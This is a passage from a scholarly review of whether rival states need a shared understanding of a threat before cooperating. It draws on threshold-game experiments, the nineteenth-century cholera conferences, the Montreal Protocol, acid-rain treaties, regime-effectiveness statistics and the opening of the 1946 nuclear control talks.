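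### What the prospect of catastrophe adds

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether people contribute more when they believe there is a catastrophe to avoid, even if they do not know its threshold. They had another 100 students play the same game with no catastrophe. These groups contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 in the 2012 groups with an uncertain threshold and 151 in those with a known one. Contributions were therefore more than half again as high with an uncertain threshold as with no catastrophe, but still far too low to avoid the catastrophe.

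The players also answered a questionnaire about trust. With a known threshold, 47 per cent said they had trusted the others "very much" to honour their pledges, compared with 10 per cent when the threshold was uncertain and 8 per cent when there was none. Students in the three conditions differed little in how much they trusted people in general, so the known threshold seems to have created the trust by giving everyone a selfish reason to keep their word. If so, rivals may not need to trust each other before they negotiate. But the students answered the questionnaire after seeing what everyone had done, so some answers may reflect hindsight.

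### How precise the knowledge must be

In their follow-up on tipping points, Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average threshold at 150 chips and tried ranges on both sides of the model's dividing line of about 15.8 chips. The comparison covers 500 students, 300 of them new and 200 from the 2012 groups that faced a threshold of exactly 150 or one between 100 and 200.

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Mean total contributed | Catastrophe | Players who gave at least their pledge |
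|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150.9 | Avoided by 8 of 10 groups | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 153.5 | Avoided for certain by 4 groups; the other 6 had a 30 to 80% chance of avoiding it | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 117.4 | Certain for all 10 groups | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 112.9 | Certain for all 10 groups | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 77.2 | Certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for 1 | 18% |

When the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips (145 to 155) to 20 (140 to 160), the average group contributed 36 fewer chips. No group facing the wider range had any chance of avoiding catastrophe, since the most generous contributed 139. Groups with the narrower range did well even though they had no obvious fair share to aim for, since 155 chips do not divide evenly among ten people.

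Agreeing precisely on where the catastrophe begins thus helped these groups much more than agreeing that it would be terrible. In the model, though, a loss that everyone knows to be larger should let players tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold. If the catastrophe cost each player 30 euros, the dividing line would move to about 31.6 chips, and groups facing ranges of 20 or 30 should be able to succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this prediction. Their results on the loss show only that players can tolerate uncertainty about its size around a given average.

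All three experiments also include the same ten groups with a known threshold and the same ten with a range of 100 chips, so they are not fully independent. The sharpest contrast, between those two conditions, comes from 200 students in one laboratory.

### Ten rounds and unknown odds

Governments negotiate for years and can respond to what others do, so other researchers have used a ten-round game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players start with 40 euros each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 euros in every round. If the group does not collect 120 euros by the end, each player may lose their remaining money. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, most groups in the original experiment fell short, and only about half succeeded even when failure carried a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. The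 players knew the exact threshold but could not communicate.

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), players proposed group targets before the first and sixth rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money for certain, the same average loss as a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. When the threshold was known to be 120 euros, all ten groups reached it. The contrast with Milinski's groups suggests that knowing the threshold helps most when players can talk about it.

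The experiment involved 180 students and mainly tested the effect of ambiguity, which means not knowing even the odds. In one version, the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of 20 from 0 to 240 euros. In the ambiguous version, a student in another room, who did not know the purpose, had assigned 52 balls to the 13 possible thresholds in any way they liked, and a draw from those balls set the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew how the student had assigned the balls. Groups contributed 121.2 euros on average when they knew the threshold, 101.4 when they knew only the odds and 83.0 when they knew neither.

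The last of these gaps may be partly chance. Once Dannenberg and colleagues allowed for each group's opening proposals and first-round contributions, the difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant. In a much larger experiment, *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022), Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues found that contributions were the same whether or not people knew the odds. They recruited 1,500 people who were representative of the Spanish population in gender, age and education. In groups of five, participants could pay to protect a safe from a thief, and good protection required either 5 or 10 euros in total. Some participants learned that the two amounts were equally likely, while others learned only that it would be one or the other.

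All the Spanish participants faced an uncertain threshold, so their behaviour doesn't show how they would have acted if they had known it. It does suggest that having agreed odds for a range of possible thresholds may matter less than narrowing that range.

In the German experiment, early contributions predicted a group's later contributions better than proposals did. When the odds were unknown, the correlation with later contributions was 0.78 for first-round contributions and 0.24 for proposals. One group began with 6 euros and ended with 26, the lowest total in the experiment, while another began with 14 and reached 118. This pattern could arise because generous people give more throughout. But 40 per cent of players facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew the threshold. An early contribution may therefore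 reassure a wary partner more than a declaration does.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of such information in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. In their experiment, 240 people at the University of Western Australia played the ten-round game for money. After the fifth round, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

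| What groups knew about the threshold (dollars) | Mean total contributed | Mean chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 120 throughout | 119.0 | 90% |
| 0 to 240 throughout | 101.4 | 42% |
| 0 to 240, then 84 to 156 | 109.4 | 38% |
| 0 to 240, then 108 to 132 | 124.2 | 61% |

The narrow warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The improvement from 42 to 61 per cent was not statistically significant, though with only ten groups in each version the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The wider warning did not significantly change contributions.

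After the narrow warning, 22 dollars from each player would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Most aimed for a total of about 120 dollars, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of catastrophe.

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that threshold uncertainty does less harm when a game has several rounds, since their unwarned groups still had a 42 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe and Barrett and Dannenberg's had almost none. But part of that difference comes from the range of possible thresholds. The threshold in the Australian experiment could have been very low, so even a modest total gave a group some chance of escape, while in the Magdeburg experiment the first 100 chips did not reduce the risk at all.

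*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later experiment with 750 people in which uncertainty did not always reduce contributions. Groups of five gave about as much when the threshold lay somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens as when it was exactly 100. But when the average threshold was 150, which required three quarters of everyone's money, groups that knew it exactly gave more than groups facing a range of 100 to 200. Uncertainty could also change the risk when contributions were the same. A group that gave 100 tokens was safe if the threshold was exactly 100, but had an even chance of disaster if it lay between 50 and 150.

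Some groups started with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway that the threshold was closer to 150. They then raised their contributions sharply, but they had given less in the early rounds, so their totals were no higher than those of groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on how contributions combine. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, uncertainty about the threshold did not affect contributions when the outcome depended on the group's total. It was particularly harmful when the outcome depended on the smallest contribution, because nobody could make up for a member who gave too little. Non-binding pledges helped in both cases.

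### Players who know different things

In all these games, members of a group had the same information about the danger. Rival governments often do not, and few experiments give players conflicting beliefs about a shared catastrophe. *Crossing the Point of No Return* (Fischbacher, Güth and Levati, 2011) comes closest. In its experiment, 384 students in Jena, Germany, played in groups of four. Every player received a number from 3 to 8, and the threshold was the sum of the group's four numbers. In some groups all four players received the same number and knew it, so they could work out the threshold. In others each player drew a separate number and saw only that one. A player who drew an 8 would expect a threshold of 24.5 on average, while a player who drew a 3 would expect 19.5.

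These players could coordinate easily, because the group would reach the threshold exactly if everyone contributed their own number. If missing the threshold cost them half their earnings, following the number was also in each player's interest, provided the others did so. Purely selfish players should therefore have behaved the same whether the numbers were private or common. But many players were unwilling to contribute enough, particularly when the numbers were private. Fischbacher and colleagues had expected something like this from people who care about fairness, since a player with a high number may suspect that others are contributing less.

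Contributions were also higher when failure cost everyone half of their earnings than when it cost 9 per cent, so a shared belief that the danger is serious can help. With a 9 per cent penalty, a selfish player did best by giving nothing, even if everyone knew the threshold. As in the threshold model, cooperation depends on whether players expect a loss large enough to deter free riding.

The experiment cannot show how much harm came from the players' different estimates, because players with private numbers were also uncertain about the threshold, and that uncertainty alone might have lowered their contributions. The players also did not really disagree. They all knew how the numbers were drawn and that each was a true part of the total, so a player with an 8 had no reason to think that a player with a 3 was mistaken or lying.

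In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) let players acquire private information about an uncertain threshold, which raised the share of pairs that reached it by 12 percentage points. The share rose by another 11 points when each player could see whether the other had acquired information, and this gain came mainly from pairs in which both had. This suggests that visible investment in research could help governments cooperate even before they share any findings.

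People who share findings may not report them honestly. Cox and Stoddard gave three players private clues about whether contributions would pay a high or a low return, and let them exchange unverifiable messages. Everyone gained if the messages were true, but each player had a reason to exaggerate the return so that the others would contribute more. Most messages were truthful and influenced what people gave. When the reward for exaggerating rose, players became less truthful and communication helped less.

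None of these experiments gives players conflicting theories of how the danger works. Researchers could test the precondition thesis directly by giving players such theories, telling each player what the others believe, and observing whether they can still agree on a target and meet it.

### From students to rival states

The students in most of these games had equal wealth and equal stakes. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues introduced inequality in an experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe. For three rounds, the software made half of each group contribute the maximum and the other half nothing. Once players could choose, those who had kept their money still gave much less than the others. The groups did far better when they could exchange pledges, because the richer players then offered to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. Inequality therefore need not prevent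 a deal, at least when everyone knows the threshold.

The experiments did not test hostility, because the students gained nothing when their partners lost. Barrett and Dannenberg's model gives a rough idea of how much hostility could matter. If each player counts every euro that the average other player loses as a gain of 50 cents, a catastrophe that costs everyone 15 euros deters each player only as much as a loss of 7.50. The dividing line then falls from 15.8 chips to about 7.7. Players who knew only that the threshold was between 145 and 155, a range of 10 chips, would be back in a prisoners' dilemma. If they knew that it was exactly 150, they would still have reason to contribute. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests that rivals need more precise knowledge of a threshold than partners do.

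The experiments also rule out secret cheating. A computer counted every contribution, and in the ten-round games everyone saw the figures after each round. Governments can hide a weapons program, and Coe and Vaynman found that inspections that would expose it may reveal too much else. Two groups in Magdeburg knew the exact threshold and failed because one member of each held back. If a state held back in the same way, the others might not discover the shortfall until it was too late to make it up.

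## Comparisons across health and environmental treaties

Players in laboratory games share one account of the danger because the experimenter gives it to them. European governments in the nineteenth century had no shared account of cholera, and they failed for four decades to agree on rules against it. Their failure is the strongest historical evidence for the thesis that rival states must agree on a threat before they cooperate against it.

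### Cholera and quarantine

The economist Richard Cooper studied those decades in *International Cooperation in Public Health as a Prologue to Macroeconomic Cooperation* (1989). He was writing in the same debate as Frankel and Rockett, but his view was closer to Branson's. He concluded that governments seldom cooperate when cooperation is costly and they disagree about which actions produce which results.

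The first International Sanitary Conference met in Paris in 1851. As Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy* recounts, its aim was to harmonise quarantine at ports, because conflicting rules were expensive and so were outbreaks. It produced no widespread commitment. (Gavi is an international vaccine alliance.)

Doctors disagreed over whether travellers or foul air spread cholera, and so over whether quarantine could stop it. Governments tended to favour the theory that suited them. Britain had the most shipping to lose, and its delegates usually argued that quarantine was useless. Mediterranean states, whose ports were the first stop for ships from the East, usually argued the opposite.

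The scientific dispute narrowed well before the treaties came. At Constantinople in 1866, most delegates accepted that people carried cholera and that it spread from India. At Vienna in 1874, delegates agreed again on transmission by people but could not choose between inspection and quarantine, so they left the choice to each government. Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1884, but the conference he attended in Rome the next year ended without a treaty. The first convention to take wide effect, reached at Venice in 1892, covered only ships travelling west through the Suez Canal. Another, at Dresden in 1893, dealt with cholera inside Europe. According to the European science-diplomacy project S4D4C, governments had drawn up international rules on quarantine, inspection and disinfection by the time plague broke out in Oporto in 1899.

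Governments did agree on smaller measures earlier. From about 1840, European delegates sat on health councils in Constantinople and Alexandria that ran quarantine in Ottoman and Egyptian ports. These councils are weak evidence against Cooper's argument because they mostly let strong states supervise weaker ones and did not require Britain and its rivals to limit themselves.

Koch's discovery settled an argument and also changed British interests. Once doctors could test for the bacterium and knew that symptoms appeared within about five days, ports could replace long detention with inspection, disinfection and a short period of observation. These precautions were cheaper for British shipping.

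The discovery did not persuade everyone. Max von Pettenkofer, one of Germany's most eminent hygienists, still doubted that the bacterium alone could cause cholera. In October 1892, eight months after the Venice signing, he drank a culture of it to make his point and became only mildly ill. That autumn, a cholera epidemic in Hamburg killed more than 8,000 people. The epidemic probably did as much as any laboratory finding to bring governments to Dresden.

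Cooper's case therefore supports a weaker claim than the thesis that rival states must agree on a threat before they cooperate against it. Effective rules against cholera did require a workable account of how it spread. But the first treaty came eight years after Koch's discovery, and during that time the terms of British passage through the Suez Canal were at least as large an obstacle as the remaining scientific doubt.

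### What negotiators knew about ozone in 1987

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. States signed it before the science was fully settled, though many people cite it as the model of a treaty that followed scientific consensus.

| Date | Science | Policy and industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone | |
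| 1978 | | The United States bans most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | | The Vienna Convention commits governments to research, but not to cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica | |
| September 1986 | | DuPont, the largest producer, accepts the need for international limits |
| September 1987 | Aircraft are still sampling the air over Antarctica | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol and agree to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
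| March 1988 | An international panel names CFCs as the main cause of the hole and reports losses over the northern mid-latitudes | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | | Governments agree in London to end CFC use by 2000 and to pay poorer countries' extra costs |

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists broadly agreed that CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone. They also agreed that a thinner ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. They had not established that ozone was falling worldwide, and their forecasts had varied widely. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1984 it predicted 2 to 4 per cent.

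None of the models had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected air currents or solar activity. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately disregarded the hole. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, add that it became clear only after the signing that the thinning was worst in the polar regions.

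The governments also disagreed about how much action was needed. The United States first asked for cuts of about 95 per cent, while the European Community, whose chemical firms exported CFCs, wanted little more than a freeze. They settled on 50 per cent through bargaining, not from any model of the atmosphere. The Soviet Union signed that December, after winning an exemption for factories already in its five-year plan.

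The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on the mechanism of the threat but not on how serious it was. The strong form of the precondition thesis requires agreement on both, so the protocol is a counterexample, though a modest one because the hardest bargaining was between allies.

The scientific consensus of March 1988 still made a large difference. DuPont decided to stop making CFCs within ten days of the panel's findings, and two years later governments replaced their commitment to halve CFC use with one to end it. They had agreed to the first treaty while the science was uncertain, but they adopted the more demanding one only after scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole.

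### Four readings of the Montreal Protocol

Haas applied his theory to the case in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). In his account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in the United Nations Environment Programme and the American government formed an epistemic community. Its members shaped the American position, and the United States then pressed the other governments. Haas thinks the British and French governments resisted for longer partly because the community had a weaker presence in those countries.

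Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that scientists with a common policy aim drove the ozone talks. Many of them avoided recommending any policy. She gives more weight to "knowledge brokers", mostly officials at the American Environmental Protection Agency, who chose how to present uncertain findings. For example, they focused on how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere, which nobody disputed, rather than on the disputed forecasts of ozone loss. Litfin also thinks the ozone hole mattered, even though the delegates had set it aside, because it made worst-case arguments respectable.

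In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson credits a scientific assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published in 1986. The assessment made it hard for any government to deny that continued growth in CFCs would eventually cause large ozone losses, and that was enough to end the case for doing nothing, even though the amount of ozone the world would lose remained unresolved. Parson's account fits the order of events better than an explanation based on the ozone hole, and it requires governments to agree on only that one point.

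Parson also rejects the popular story that DuPont supported a treaty because it already had substitutes to sell. The company had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that they could be ready in about five years if rules gave customers a reason to pay for them. The treaty created much of the market that made substitutes worth developing, and once they existed, they made further cuts easier. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite Benedick's account that West Germany concluded that substitutes for nearly all uses were close to commercial feasibility, and then announced that it would phase out CFCs by 1995.

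In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett explains cooperation under the Montreal Protocol by the payoffs to each country. He cites an American government estimate that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. On those figures, the United States gained from restraint whatever others did, so it was not in a prisoners' dilemma. Other countries had more reason to free ride, which the protocol discouraged by banning trade in CFCs with non-members. A country that stayed out could not buy CFCs from members or sell to them, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined.

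Poorer countries needed a further incentive. China and India accepted the science by 1990 but would not join at their own expense. The London fund offered 160 million dollars over three years, plus another 80 million if those two countries joined, and both were members by 1992. The money changed their position, which suggests that agreement on the science alone would not have brought them in.

Haas's and Barrett's accounts are largely compatible. The American estimate of benefits depended on what scientists had said about ozone and skin cancer, so expert knowledge had already shaped the payoffs that Barrett takes as his starting point. Haas and Barrett disagree about what sustained the treaty afterwards, and on this the evidence from China and India favours Barrett.

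### Acid rain across the Cold War divide

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is a better test of cooperation between rivals, because countries from both Cold War blocs signed it in Geneva in November 1979. Sweden and Norway had complained for years that sulphur from other countries' chimneys was acidifying their lakes. During the 1970s, a monitoring programme by the OECD, a group of Western industrial economies, confirmed that sulphur travelled hundreds of miles. Scientists were much less sure how much damage it did, particularly to forests, and Britain and West Germany were sceptical.

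The talks that led to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution began largely as a way to keep détente going. In 1975 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed pan-European conferences on energy, transport and the environment for that purpose, and Western governments found the environment the least awkward of the three. The Scandinavians wanted to reduce the sulphur pollution that was acidifying their lakes, and Moscow wanted a diplomatic success with the West. They could sign the same text for different reasons, which makes the convention an incompletely theorised agreement.

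The convention was also very weak. Governments promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution, with no figures or dates. Signing therefore committed them to almost nothing, and the convention shows only that rivals can reach a first agreement without a shared assessment of the threat.

Members of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol made a costly promise to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels. West Germany had switched to supporting cuts in 1982, when reports of dying forests alarmed the public. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe the 30 per cent figure as a purely political choice without a narrow ecological basis. They also report that the British environment department was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain also objected to the 1980 baseline, because its emissions had fallen during the 1970s and an earlier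 baseline would have made the target easy to meet. This objection was about how to divide the effort, so better science would not have resolved it.

Several members of the Helsinki Protocol could meet the target with policies they had already planned, so high compliance is poor evidence that the treaty reduced emissions. The 1994 Oslo Protocol was more ambitious. It set different cuts for different countries, based partly on maps of how much acid each region's soils and lakes could tolerate. Scientists had produced those maps through the convention's working groups.

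### Which knowledge separates treaties from failures

Cholera, ozone depletion and acid rain all led to treaties, so these cases cannot show whether knowledge was missing where governments failed to reach one. In *Science and international environmental policy*, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov (2006) compared the ozone and acid-rain treaties with two failures, forests and coral reefs, for which governments have made no binding treaty. He distinguished between knowledge of a problem's extent, causes and consequences, and asked which of the three was present in each case. The table shows roughly what governments knew during the main talks.

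| Problem | Extent | Causes | Consequences across borders | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Uncertain before 1988 | Mechanism understood, hole unexplained | Well understood | Yes |
| Acid rain | Partly measured | Largely understood | Sulphur flows measured, damage less so | Yes |
| Forests | Well measured | Well understood | Little established | No |
| Coral reefs | Patchy, much of it anecdotal | Partly understood | Hardly studied | No |

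Knowledge of a problem's cross-border consequences distinguishes the successes from the failures, and Dimitrov concludes that treaties require this kind of knowledge. Knowledge of a problem's extent does not distinguish them, and knowledge of its causes does little better. Governments knew more about the rate of deforestation, for example, than about the loss of ozone in 1987.

His explanation follows from the games between two states. A government will pay for other countries' restraint only if it believes that their behaviour affects it. Measurements of shrinking forests do not show that Canada suffers when Brazil cuts down trees. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) reports that Brazil used this lack of evidence to argue that forests were national resources, not a global commons. Even diplomats from Canada, which wanted a treaty, admitted that national policies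 could deal with the problem.

The forest talks also show that governments can negotiate at length without committing to anything. From 1995 to 1997 a United Nations panel drew up about 300 proposals, none of them binding. A new forum met in 2001, and in another incompletely theorised agreement, both supporters and opponents of a forest treaty worked to make it powerless. The United States, Brazil and other opponents did not want the forum to interfere with national policy. Canada, France, Norway and Russia, which supported a treaty, wanted the forum to achieve nothing so that the need for a treaty would be obvious.

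Forests are a poor test of the effect of knowledge because there were many other obstacles to an agreement. Dimitrov and colleagues list American opposition, logging and farming interests, and the uneven spread of forests, which would have put most of the burden on a few countries. Coral reefs are a better test. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, no interest group opposed protection, tourist firms and drug companies stood to gain from it, and the United States, Japan, France and Australia supported international efforts. Scientists and campaigners were also active. Representatives of 80 governments joined a coral reef partnership, but its members unanimously preferred to keep it informal. Reports by the global monitoring network described the extent and causes of the reefs' decline but left out its consequences.

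Coral reefs count against Haas in one respect, since experts shared an aim but no treaty followed. *Paradise lost*, which compares scientists' responses to several environmental crises, puts part of the blame on the experts. It finds that scientists studying acid rain took less than a decade to go from first recognizing the problem to producing a framework that policymakers could use, and attributes this partly to their avoiding arguments over methods. It argues that coral scientists failed to avoid such arguments.

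Coral reefs have no treaty of their own, but IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, counts over 230 international agreements with provisions on them, though none has effectively protected them. IISD also names climate change as a main cause of the reefs' decline. If IISD is right, serious protection would require cuts in greenhouse gases, which many interests do oppose, and coral is a less clear case than it seemed in 2007.

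Dimitrov's finding has two possible interpretations. Governments may have failed to act on forests because scientists had not yet discovered the cross-border harm. Or most of the harm may really be local, in which case governments had little to gain from a treaty and more research would not have produced one. Telling these apart requires a case in which scientists missed large cross-border effects for a long time. Arctic haze, the winter smog that winds carry north from Eurasia, is close to such a case. According to *Science and International Environmental Nonregimes*, scientists rediscovered the haze in 1971, but governments had lost their chance of a treaty by 2000, mainly because of factors related to the science.

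Even on the favourable interpretation, Dimitrov's evidence supports only part of the precondition thesis. Governments need to believe that a danger crosses borders before they cooperate against it, but they can cooperate without agreeing on its extent, as they did in 1987.

Some efforts also failed for reasons unrelated to facts about a danger. Dimitrov and colleagues describe data privacy talks between the United States and the European Union. Both sides recognised that common rules would benefit them, and they met regularly through the early 1990s, but each wanted the rules to follow its own law. By 2000 they had only a patchy arrangement that many American firms ignored.

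### Vulnerability and the cost of acting

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explain governments' positions without relying on the influence of an expert community. They sort countries into four groups by how badly each suffers from the pollution and how much it would have to pay to reduce it, as a share of national income.

| | Low cost of cutting | High cost of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| High vulnerability | Pusher | Intermediate |
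| Low vulnerability | Bystander | Dragger |

Pushers would be expected to demand strict rules and draggers to resist them. Bystanders have little reason to care either way, while intermediates face a conflict between harm and expense. For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used skin cancer rates to measure vulnerability. For acid rain, they compared the acid falling on a country with what its ecosystems could tolerate, and took the cost of cutting sulphur from an economic model. Governments' positions broadly matched their groups. Norway and Sweden pushed for sulphur cuts, while Britain, whose sulphur the prevailing winds carried out to sea and on to Scandinavia, resisted them.

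The measures are crude. Skin cancer has causes other than a thin ozone layer, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta concede. For acid rain, they used ecological data from 1991 to explain decisions governments made in 1985, which assumes that governments sensed a vulnerability scientists had not yet mapped. With so few countries, a rough match could also be partly due to chance.

Science still matters in the interest-based explanation, because a government needs some estimate of its own vulnerability. But it does not need to agree with another government's estimate, so a pusher and a bystander can sign the same treaty. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis that states must agree on a threat before they cooperate against it.

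*International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment* (Dietz, 2015) considers governments' interests together with uncertainty. It compares two successes, the ozone treaty and the rules on long-lived poisons such as DDT, with two failures, on Arctic haze and forests. Governments tolerated scientific uncertainty better when it affected only the benefits of acting and they expected the costs to be low. This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty about impacts did little to hinder cooperation.

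### Counting regimes

Case studies of four or five problems can mislead, so other researchers have coded many regimes, the sets of rules that states agree on for an issue. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published the first of the two main data sets in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002). They divided 14 regimes into components and phases, which gave 44 cases, 37 of them usable. Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn followed in 2006 with the International Regimes Database, which divides 23 regimes into 92 elements.

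*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) brings the two data sets together. In both, specialists who knew the cases used short scales to score how well people understood the problem and how much states' interests conflicted. The table gives the average correlation of each factor with success, after controlling for the other main factors one at a time. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear relation in which success fell as the factor rose, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

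| Measure of success | Data set | Poor understanding of the problem | Conflict of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| States changed their behaviour | Miles and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| The regime solved the problem | Miles and colleagues | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| The regime improved compliance | International Regimes Database | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| The regime eased the problem | International Regimes Database | −0.20 | −0.31 |

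Poor understanding of a problem is moderately correlated with failure on every measure. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for about an eighth of the variation in outcomes. Uncertainty did the most harm when states' interests also clashed, a combination that Breitmeier and colleagues call lethal. Clashing interests mattered less when states understood the problem well.

Underdal estimated a 95 per cent chance of a significant change in behaviour when institutions were capable, the problem was well understood and interests did not clash badly. The chance fell to 11 per cent when institutions were weak, the problem was poorly understood and interests clashed severely. All three conditions differ between the two cases, so the gap is weak evidence of how much knowledge alone matters.

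In further tests on the larger database, Breitmeier and colleagues looked separately at whether states complied with a regime and whether it eased the problem. When they considered several factors together, each step up in uncertainty, on a scale of at most three values, cut the odds of high compliance by about 86 per cent. Uncertainty taken alone had no significant relation to whether the regime eased the problem. Detailed and demanding rules were the best predictor of that. Knowledge of a danger may therefore do more to help states comply with agreements than to help them make effective ones.

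Breitmeier and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that regularly accompanied success. Good knowledge appeared in every combination that led to success in the larger database, and in all but one in the smaller. The exception combined capable institutions with a balance of power that favoured the states pushing for action. Good knowledge alone never guaranteed success. These findings are the closest the statistics come to supporting the precondition thesis, but each combination rested on a handful of cases, and the results depended on where the researchers drew the line between "high" and "low".

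The database's 172 observations are also not all independent. Two experts scored 80 of the 92 elements, and the researchers counted each expert's scores separately. Because these paired scores describe the same element, and many elements belong to the same treaty, the tests probably overstate the statistical significance of the results.

### Missing failures and knowledge that treaties make

Both data sets contain only problems for which states had already created a regime. They can show whether regimes succeed more often when the problem is well understood, but not whether governments must understand a problem before they can agree to create a regime. Underdal himself warned that the whole field may be biased towards positive findings for this reason.

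The earlier example of 100 dangers shows how serious this is. Rivals had consensus on 50 of them, and 30 of their 40 deals concerned those 50. A researcher who studied only the deals would find that three quarters came with consensus, and might conclude that consensus helped. But rivals could have made the same 40 deals if they had consensus on 90 dangers. They would then have made deals on a third of those 90 and on all 10 of the dangers where they disagreed, so consensus would seem to hinder cooperation. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher would also have to study the dangers that led to no deal. Dimitrov and colleagues make a similar point about experts, who look essential in studies of successful treaties but were just as active on coral reefs, where no treaty resulted.

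The direction of cause is also uncertain, because regimes produce knowledge. On scales from 0 to 1, regimes in the two data sets scored 0.82 and 0.78 for improving knowledge, but those in the smaller set scored only 0.46 for solving the problem. In the smaller set, regimes that added more to knowledge also changed behaviour more, with an average correlation of 0.59. In the larger set, the average correlation between adding to knowledge and compliance was weaker, at 0.28. When knowledge and success appear together late in a treaty's life, the treaty may have produced both.

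Hindsight could exaggerate the link further. Specialists scored most of these problems years after the main talks, when they knew how each regime had turned out. They could easily remember the ozone problem as well understood in 1987, though scientists explained the hole only six months later. Dividing regimes into phases helps a little, but Breitmeier and colleagues admit that both data sets are too crude to follow how a regime develops. Their model predicted many of the cases in which a regime became more effective over time, but none of those in which it became less effective.

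The treaties' own histories show more clearly how cooperation can lead to consensus. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its limits at least every four years using expert assessments, and those reviews supported successive rounds of tighter limits. The acid-rain convention took over a European monitoring programme begun in 1977, and a 1984 protocol gave the programme regular funding. Its estimates of how much sulphur each country sent to every other made it harder for exporters to deny their share, and were used in setting the 1994 cuts. Countries on both sides of the Cold War divide thus began measuring together two years before the convention, but agreed on the figures that justified the stricter cuts only years after it.

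## Nuclear talks from 1946 to 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while each regarded the other as the danger, so their talks are a harder test of the precondition thesis than most environmental treaties. No government wanted its people to catch cholera or its lakes to turn acid, but a government that owns nuclear weapons usually wants its rival to fear them. The table shows how three of the negotiations ended.

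| Negotiation | What experts agreed | What governments believed | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Control was technically feasible | Washington expected to keep its lead for years; Moscow wanted its own bomb | Nothing |
| Test ban, 1958 to 1963 | In 1958, that a network of stations could police a ban; in 1959, very little about underground tests | Washington feared secret tests; Moscow suspected delaying tactics | A ban on tests everywhere except underground |
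| Missile defence, 1969 to 1972 | Many American experts and some Soviet ones thought defences would speed up the arms race | American officials disagreed among themselves; Soviet motives remain unclear | A limit of two defensive sites each |

### The plan to control atomic energy

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries. It asked the commission how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons, and protect states that complied from states that cheated. Only the United States had the bomb, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build one.

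The most detailed American plan came in March from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants did not think inspecting national plants would be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's supply of fissionable material and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its owners' intentions.

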